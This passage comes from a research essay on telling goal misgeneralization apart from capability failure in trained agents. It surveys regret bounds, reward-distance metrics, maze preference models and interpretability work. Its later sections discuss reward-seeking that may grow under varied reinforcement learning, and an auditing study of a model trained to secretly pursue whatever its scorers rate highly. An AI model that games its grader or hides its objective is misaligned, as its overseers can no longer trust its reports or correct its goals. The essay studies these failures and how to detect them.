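Even with this assumption, their first result is negative. If the agent asks the mentor in a vanishing share of steps, its worst-case regret approaches 1, which means catastrophe is nearly certain where the mentor would have been safe. Suppose situations lie on a line divided into 10,000 sections, and the safe action in one section gives no clue about the next. An agent that asks 100 times must guess in at least 9,900 sections. With L equal to 1, a wrong guess raises the chance of catastrophe in that step by an average of only 0.000025.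 But over a million steps the agent guesses wrong about half a million times, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe falls to about four in a million.

The positive result requires the mentor's policy to come from a known class that is simple enough to learn if there were no catastrophes. The agent learns to predict the mentor, and it asks the mentor whenever no earlier example that is similar enough supports the action it is about to take. Both its total regret and the share of steps in which it asks go to 0 as the number of steps grows.

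*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to agents that must also earn reward, in environments where actions have permanent effects and nobody resets the agent. Average regret per step, now measured against what the mentor would have earned from the same start, goes to 0, as does the rate of asking for help. The proof adds and subtracts the reward for taking the mentor's actions in the agent's states. This divides regret into the reward lost by reaching worse states and the reward lost by acting worse than the mentor would in those states. A wrong goal or a lack of skill could cause either loss, so the division doesn't separate the two failures.

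The bounds on regret per step and on the rate of asking shrink slowly, roughly as T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is how many numbers describe a situation. With ten numbers and a million steps, this factor is still 0.53, and reducing it to 0.01 would take 10⁴⁴ steps. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, but note that starting from existing data could improve the bounds considerably.

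The agent must also observe its situation fully and measure distances perfectly, which amounts to having a flawless detector of unfamiliar situations. In CoinRun, if moving the coin barely changes the measured distance from familiar levels, the agent treats the new level as familiar and runs past the coin without asking the mentor. Local generalization also fails unless L is very large. If copying the mentor's move from a familiar level lowers the payoff by 1 and the measured distance is 0.01, L must be at least 100.

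Where its assumptions hold, the 2025 theorem limits how far the agent's average proxy reward per step can end up from the mentor's, which a bound on loss does not. The agent never observes rewards, and the theorem holds for every reward function with values between 0 and 1, so it applies to both a proxy reward R̃ and 1 − R̃. The first application prevents the agent's average proxy reward from ending up much lower than the mentor's, and the second prevents it from ending up much higher. The paper does not draw this consequence, but it follows easily from the theorem. If the mentor stops at moved coins, an agent that kept running to the wall would eventually violate the theorem's bound. So would an agent that kept freezing, because the proxy could be a reward for standing still.

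However, regret is always measured against the mentor, who may not be pursuing the intended goal. If the mentor always runs right, an agent that learns to do the same has zero regret, even though it misses every moved coin that is not in its path.

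## What would a theory that separates the two failures have to contain?

A theory that separates goal misgeneralization from capability misgeneralization has to include the goal the system actually pursues as well as the intended one. It needs a measure of competence that applies to any goal the system might pursue, a measure of distance between the two goals, and an account of which goal training is likely to produce. It also needs evidence from inside the system for cases where behaviour doesn't show which failure occurred. Researchers have useful results on each of these, but don't yet have a single theory that connects them.

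### Competence at an unknown goal

Most measures of competence require a specified task. Measuring an agent's knowledge of the world seems to avoid this requirement, because an agent that can predict the effects of its actions can better pursue almost any goal.

The idea that successful control requires a model of the environment goes back to a 1970 theorem by Conant and Ashby. *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety* (Nayebi, 2026) points out that their notion of a model can be trivial. On simple tasks, an agent that always takes the same action can succeed without predicting anything. Policy A is such an agent in training, where it gets every coin by always running right.

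*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) excludes such cases by requiring the agent to do well under a wide range of changes to its environment. The paper proves that, for almost all environments of the kind it considers, the agent's optimal policies across those changes contain enough information to reconstruct the causes of its utility and their probabilities. If the agent is only nearly optimal, the reconstruction is approximate, and for small regret its error grows in proportion to the regret. The theorem assumes that the agent's decision doesn't influence the other causes of its utility, so it doesn't apply to most tasks with several steps.

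An invented example illustrates the idea behind the proof. An agent bets on whether a machine will show red or green, and earns 1 if it is right. The experimenter announces that, with probability q, a machine that always shows green will replace the usual one. The agent bets on red when q is small and switches to green at q = 2/7. At that point both bets must look equally good to the agent, so (1 − 2/7) times its probability of red on the usual machine equals one half. The agent therefore acts as if the usual machine shows red 70% of the time.

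Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General Agents Contain World Models*, proved a similar result for tasks with many steps. As Nayebi summarizes the conditions, the agent never chooses its actions by chance, observes its environment fully and performs well enough at each of a wide variety of goals that take several steps to reach. Suppose that, for every goal with up to n steps, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Then its policy determines an estimate of the probability P that an action in one state leads to another state, with an error of at most

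√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The estimate comes from giving the agent two ways to succeed, such as an action working at most 75 times in 100 tries or working more than 75 times. The agent's first move commits it to one of the two. The threshold at which it switches its choice indicates how often it expects the action to work. If the true probability is 0.8, n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 6 percentage points. Richens and colleagues proved that no such estimate is possible for agents that are good only at one-step goals.

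Both theorems take the goal as given. The 2025 result applies to agents that accept goals as instructions, but a CoinRun agent has no input for them. An agent that fails at the intended goal doesn't perform well enough to meet the theorems' conditions, so neither theorem implies anything about what it has learned. One could apply the 2024 theorem with the proxy as the utility, but it would recover only the causes of that utility. An agent whose goal is to reach the wall has to learn about pits and ledges but not about coins. This fits the suggestion by Trinh and colleagues that the CoinRun agent's network doesn't represent the coin. Even knowledge of the world is therefore not a goal-neutral measure of competence.

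The betting example also depends on knowing the payoffs. If the agent secretly values a correct bet on red twice as much as a correct bet on green, a switch at q = 2/7 means it thinks red has a probability of about 47%. Amin and Singh could infer rewards from an agent's choices between gambles because they knew the odds, while Richens and Everitt can infer the odds because they know the rewards. When goal misgeneralization is suspected, the observer knows neither the rewards nor the odds.

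Better experiments can sometimes recover both what an agent believes and what it wants. If an agent would rather bet on red than on green for the same prize, it presumably thinks red is more likely, however much it values the prize. Leonard Savage built a theory of rational choice on such comparisons in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). An agent whose preferences obey Savage's consistency axioms acts as if it maximized expected utility, using one set of probabilities and one utility function. Competence could then mean making consistent choices based on accurate probabilities, whatever the agent wants.

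That is probably the most promising definition, but it requires prizes that are worth the same to the agent whichever event occurs, and an experimenter who can offer them. An incompetent agent is also likely to violate the axioms, and the theory then provides no utility function for measuring how bad the agent's mistakes are.

### A distance between goals that limits regret

The difference Δ in the earlier two-term inequality is a poor distance between goals because it depends on the units of each reward. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) addresses this with a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). EPIC removes any potential shaping from two reward functions and computes the correlation ρ between what is left. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for rewards that differ only in units and shaping, and 1 for exact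 opposites.

EPIC doesn't use information about how the environment responds to actions, so it can count differences between rewards that don't affect how policies rank in that environment. For example, if two rewards differ only in how they distribute the same expected reward among an action's possible outcomes, they rank all policies in the same order, but the EPIC distance between them can be above 0.

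Skalse, Farnik and colleagues (2023) corrected this in *STARC* (Standardised Reward Comparison). A STARC metric replaces each reward function with a canonical version, which is the same for all rewards that differ only by potential shaping and redistribution. It then divides each canonical version by its size and measures the distance between the results.

One can do the calculation by hand for a single choice. In a level where the coin has moved, suppose the agent can stop, run to the end or freeze. "Get the coin" assigns these options rewards of (1, 0, 0), and "run right" assigns them (0, 1, 0). Subtracting each list's average gives (2/3, −1/3, −1/3) and (−1/3, 2/3, −1/3). If a list's size is its largest entry, ignoring signs, then dividing each list by its size gives (1, −½, −½) and (−½, 1, −½). The largest gap between matching entries is 1.5, on a scale from 0 to 2. Multiplying the "run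 right" rewards by ten would not change this figure.

The main theorem connects this distance to regret. Write d(R, R̃) for the distance between the two goals. For each environment there is a constant U such that, whenever π₂ does at least as well as π₁ under R̃,

V^R(π₁) − V^R(π₂) ≤ U · d(R, R̃) · (max V^R − min V^R)

where the maximum and minimum run over all policies. If π₁ is the best policy for the intended goal and π₂ the best for the proxy, the left-hand side is the goal part of a shortfall. Skalse, Farnik and colleagues also proved a converse with a smaller constant, so a large distance always means that some policy looks at least as good as another under R̃ and is much worse under R. The metric therefore can't exaggerate or understate the possible harm by more than a constant factor.

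The distance between two goals is specific to an environment, though, and can change completely in another. In the example of the button that leads to a green or a red room, the two goals differ only by redistribution when the odds are equal, so their distance is 0. With a 90% chance of the green room, pressing the button is worth 0 under one goal and 8 under the other, while leaving it alone is worth 1 under both. The goals now rank the two options in opposite orders, and the same calculation as above gives a distance of 2, the largest possible. A theory of goal misgeneralization therefore needs the distance in the target environment, which requires knowing how that environment works.

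The theory also needs a distance that reflects the worst disagreement, because low average disagreement gives little protection against high regret. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) studied reward learning, in which a program learns a reward function from data, such as human ratings, and a policy then maximizes the learned reward. They proved that a sufficiently low average error guarantees low regret when the data cover every situation and action. But for any fixed average error above zero, some realistic data distributions allow a learned reward to meet that error and still produce a policy with high regret.

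Suppose a model can give any of a million answers to a question, and the raters' data cover all of them equally. The learned reward is correct for 999,999 answers but scores the remaining one, which is worthless, above all the others. Its average error is about one in a million, but a policy that maximizes the learned reward gives the worthless answer every time. Developers often penalize such policies for moving too far from an earlier model, but Fluri and colleagues proved that similar failures remain possible with this kind of penalty.

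In that setting, researchers can at least inspect the learned reward, because it is a program. In goal misgeneralization, nobody has written R̃ down, so the STARC metrics can compare the intended goal with a suspected proxy only after someone has proposed that proxy.

### Which of the fitting goals does training select?

Friedl and colleagues' lemma allows for training to produce a wrong goal but does not indicate how likely that is. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young try to predict the goal from the training history.

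The researchers trained agents to reach an object in 8-by-8 mazes. Each maze contained a single object in one of three colours and one of four shapes, such as a red cross. They trained twelve agents on one object each, then trained copies of these on a second object, which added 96 agents for a total of 108 in the main analysis. They tested every agent for 100 episodes in each of 276 new environments, which contained different pairs of objects. Some of these objects had a colour or shape that no agent had met in training.

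Nothing in training required the agents to choose between objects in any orderly way. To find out whether they did, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, much as chess federations rate players, and assumed that

Pr[A over B] = σ(score(A) − score(B))

where σ is again the function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. They fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and predicted the rest. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.73% of the held-out pairs. The agents therefore had fairly coherent preferences in situations that training had left open, which is evidence against plain confusion, and the test didn't require anyone to guess a proxy.

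Shape generally influenced these preferences more than colour did. Agents often still valued a feature they had learned to value in the first stage of training after the second stage, even when the second object lacked it. If the two objects shared a feature, agents valued it more strongly, and valued the second object's new feature less than they otherwise would have.

To predict these preferences, Brown and Young developed a method called latent policy gradients. It replaces a network of 4.8 million parameters with a list w of ten numbers, one for each colour and shape. The value of an object with features φ is φ · Sw, where the matrix S records how easily agents learn about each feature and how far they confuse one feature with another. The method then simulates training by adjusting w in whatever direction would make the simulated agent reach its training object more often. In the version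 without distracting objects, training to convergence moves w until the object's value reaches a fixed level, 1/τ:

new w = old w + [ (1/τ − φ · S(old w)) / ‖Sᵀφ‖² ] · Sᵀφ

Suppose that S treats all features alike, that w starts at 0 and that 1/τ is 4. Training on a red cross raises the values of "red" and "cross" to 2 each. A black cross is now worth 2, so further training on black crosses adds only another 2, which the rule divides equally between "black" and "cross". The final values are 2 for red, 3 for cross and 1 for black. The simulated agent therefore values a red ring at 2 and a black ring at 1, and chooses the red one about 73% of the time, even though it was last trained on something black. Training on the black cross alone would have made "black" worth 2.

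The model used a single set of 57 parameters, fitted to 298 agents, including some that had trained with distracting objects present. It predicted preferences better than the alternatives tested. Parameters fitted only to agents with one stage of training also worked for agents with two, which is stronger evidence for the model than a good fit to the same kind of data. A simpler version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so the order explains only a small part of the variation.

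This does predict goals from training, but only in a very small world. The experiments used one type of network and one learning algorithm, with a single random seed for each agent, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek had found that the seed alone can change what a maze agent prefers. The model also doesn't represent incompetence separately. It allows for an agent reaching neither object, but it sets the probability of reaching a lone object to σ of that object's value. An agent that wants the object but gets lost half the time therefore receives the same value, 0, as one that is indifferent to it.

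For language models, researchers have begun with a more general question, which is how training changes the frequency of any trait. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, use an equation that George Price introduced in evolutionary biology. Let s be a score for how strongly an answer shows the trait, and let ω be the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. Then

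change in average trait = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω · Δs]

The first term is the covariance between the trait and the change in probability. The second term covers any change in how the same answer scores, and is 0 if the answer alone determines the trait.

For example, suppose half of a model's answers follow a hint from the user, and 80% of those are correct, compared with 40% of the others. A training step that rewards only correctness multiplies the probability of each correct answer by 1.2 and of each wrong one by 0.7. The share of answers that follow the hint rises from 50% to 55%, although the reward did not depend on hints.

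Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a model with half a billion parameters, trained on multiple-choice arithmetic with hints that were right between 10% and 90% of the time. They measured how much a wrong hint could influence the model's answers, and the equation closely accounted for the change in this influence over 100 training steps.

A proxy goal could spread in the same way, but we can't use the equation to forecast this, because it is an identity and computing ω requires the model after the step. If we measure the trait in levels where the coin has moved, and training contains no such levels, ω depends on how the network generalizes, which is what a theory should predict. The equation also applies equally well to a tendency to freeze.

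Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that quantifies the training pressures that make traits more or less common. It verifies the framework in experiments with different training pipelines and models. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes, using a toy mathematical model, that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In that model, reward-seeking can start out very improbable and still dominate after sufficiently diverse training, and the rarer it is at the start, the more diversity this takes.

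A simplified calculation, separate from that model, shows why variety could matter so much. Suppose a general strategy of working out what the grader will reward competes with a habit that earns reward in only one environment. The general strategy starts with odds of one in a million against the habit, and each training step that reinforces either of them multiplies its weight by 1.1. If all 200 training steps take place in one environment, they reinforce both equally and the odds don't change. If the steps are spread evenly over ten environments, each with its own habit, the general strategy still gets 200 reinforcements while each habit gets 20. The odds then grow by a factor of 1.1¹⁸⁰, or about 28 million, which makes the general strategy about 28 times as likely as any one habit.

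The hypothesis is troubling because varied training is also the obvious remedy for narrow proxies such as "run right". Variety may remove these proxies but favour a goal that, by definition, fits every training environment. In a related prediction, Højmark and colleagues expected reward-seeking in o3 to grow as reinforcement learning went on, because tracking the grader earns high reward under almost any reward function.

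The evidence is still thin. Reward-seeking grew in the one o3 run examined. But *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and found no such effect. This was a project for a training course on a different model, so it doesn't refute the o3 result. If the hypothesis about variety is right, differences in training variety might explain the disagreement, but someone would have to measure them. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) says the field lacks a concise theory that predicts such large-scale outcomes from individual training updates.

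### Evidence from inside the network

Two networks with the same behaviour may compute it differently, so examining their internals offers information that Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem leaves out. Asking a system about its goal is less reliable. Friedl and colleagues proved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no training strategy based on feedback about behaviour alone is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. Their theorem covers questions about the environment whose answers developers can't observe. Developers can't observe a system's goal either, so its answers about its goal deserve at least as much caution.

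Some of the clearest internal evidence about a misgeneralized goal comes from a maze agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to find cheese near the top right corner. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) identifies eleven channels in the agent's network that track where the cheese is. Changing the activity in these channels could partly redirect the agent to other places. If an agent's network tracks the cheese and the agent can navigate to it, but it goes to the corner anyway, poor perception doesn't explain the failure.

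The control was only partial, and the researchers found that the network had several redundant representations of the cheese's location. Finding a representation that tracks an object also doesn't show that the agent is pursuing the object, since an agent needs to represent a pit to avoid it. To show that a representation works as a goal, researchers have to change it and observe that the agent heads for the new target with its usual skill in a range of mazes.

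To test whether auditors can discover a language model's hidden goal, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do whatever it believed the programs that score its answers would rate highly. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, they report that four teams investigated the model without knowing this. Three uncovered the objective, but the fourth, which had access to neither the model's weights nor its training data, did not. The successful teams used several methods, including searches of the training data and sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into features that people can often interpret. The result is encouraging for auditors with full access, but it doesn't show that internal evidence alone would have been enough.

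In that experiment, researchers had also put the goal into the model themselves. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) compared a model's internal activity before and after further training on a narrow subject. The difference revealed that subject, even on the first few words of unrelated text. Mixing ordinary text into the training data largely removed these traces. Methods that succeed on specially built models may therefore be detecting the way researchers built them. The comparison also identified the subject of the training rather than a goal, so it could show that a model was trained on financial advice without showing whether the model aims to make clients prosper.

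Measuring a goal throughout training is also difficult because training can change how a network represents a concept. A feature that once tracked "the grader approves" may later track something else. The second term of the Price equation represents this change, but that term is hard to interpret. Soubki and colleagues avoided the problem in their test of internal features by training only the layers after the one they measured, which kept its representation fixed. Developers can't use this method when they train the whole network.

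The most useful internal evidence for separating the two failures would show both what the system predicts and what goal it pursues. In the earlier example, two medical AIs both choose the wrong treatment. One aims at health but wrongly predicts that treatment 0 will help, while the other predicts correctly but aims at a blood test result. If researchers could read each system's forecast of the patient's health, they could tell the two apart. They would also have to confirm that each system uses its forecast when it decides, because a network can contain accurate information that doesn't affect its choices.

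### A guarantee in two parts

Suppose these pieces were in place. One can then state the kind of guarantee they would support. Let 𝒢 be a class of goals that excludes contrived ones, such as "do exactly what this policy does". The guarantee would be that, with probability at least 1 − p over training runs, there is some goal R̃ in 𝒢 for which both of the following hold in the target environment:

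- The agent's regret under R̃, divided by the size of R̃, is at most c.
- The distance d(R, R̃) is at most g.

The number c limits incompetence and g limits how wrong the goal is. Together they limit loss on the intended goal. Use the canonical versions of the rewards, with sizes n and ñ, and let d be the largest gap between matching entries after division. Shaping and redistribution don't affect regret, and division by the size only rescales it. At each step the two standardized rewards differ by at most d, so over a discounted run the returns differ by at most d/(1 − γ). The earlier two-term inequality then becomes

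G^R(π)/n ≤ G^R̃(π)/ñ + 2d(R, R̃)/(1 − γ) ≤ c + 2g/(1 − γ)

This is an elementary derivation, not a published theorem, and unlike the earlier version it doesn't depend on the units of either reward.

Knowing c and g separately is more informative than knowing only their combined total. In a task with a single decision, where the factor 1/(1 − γ) drops out, a system with c = 0.12 and g = 0 has the same guaranteed limit, 0.12, as one with c = 0.02 and g = 0.05. More practice at its own goal could lower the first system's limit to 0, but could never lower the second's below 0.10. A developer who knew only the total would have no reason to treat the two systems differently.

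Nobody can yet supply these numbers for a realistic system. The value of p would have to come from a theory of training, and Brown and Young have such a model only for small mazes. A transfer bound written for R̃ could supply c if the source and target were close. In the coin example, the bound gives 0.5 for every policy, so c would have to come from observing the agent or from a theorem about how skills carry over to new settings. The distance g is easy to compute for two known rewards in a small, known environment, but none of those conditions holds for a large language model in general use.

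Even then, c and g are upper limits, so the guarantee would not identify the cause of a particular failure. To find the cause, one would search 𝒢 for goals at which the agent did well in the new setting. A failure with high regret under R would count as goal misgeneralization if the agent's regret was at most c under some other goal in 𝒢, and as capability misgeneralization if its regret was more than c under every goal in 𝒢. This rule puts each failure in exactly one category, but a larger 𝒢 or a higher c turns some capability failures into goal failures.

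### Systems with no single goal

The guarantee assumes that a single goal in 𝒢 describes the agent well throughout the target environment, but many systems may have no such goal. Mini and colleagues found that their maze agent pursued different goals in different contexts, sometimes the cheese and sometimes the corner. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes several motivations that training could favour, such as seeking reward over a whole episode and seeking the return that follows a single action. It presents them as idealized cases with blurry boundaries, and its author doesn't expect AI systems to develop clear-cut versions of them.

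*Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) proposes a different vocabulary for language models. A cognitive pattern is a computation inside the system that influences its actions and can become active in particular contexts. In one example, a robot grabs trash whenever its trash detector responds near the centre of its view. Training strengthens some patterns and weakens others. In these terms, an agent that runs past a coin may have one pattern for running and another for jumping, with no representation of a place it is trying to reach.

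Every policy maximizes some reward function, so such an agent has one too, but it may be little more than a list of what the agent does. Using it to divide the agent's failures into a competence part and a goal part would give an exact split that explains nothing. If many systems work this way, their failures can't in general be divided like this, because the division requires a goal that exists apart from the behaviour.

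The maze results suggest that this view doesn't apply equally to all systems. Brown and Young fitted scores to some of the agents' choices, and those scores predicted most of the others, so a short list of preferences summarized those agents fairly well. Researchers can measure how well a goal predicts new behaviour, and could use that to decide when separating the two failures is worth attempting. If one goal predicts an agent's choices in many unfamiliar settings, it makes sense to ask how skilfully the agent pursues it. If no goal does, researchers can still record which situations activate which patterns, and score the results under each goal that people care about.
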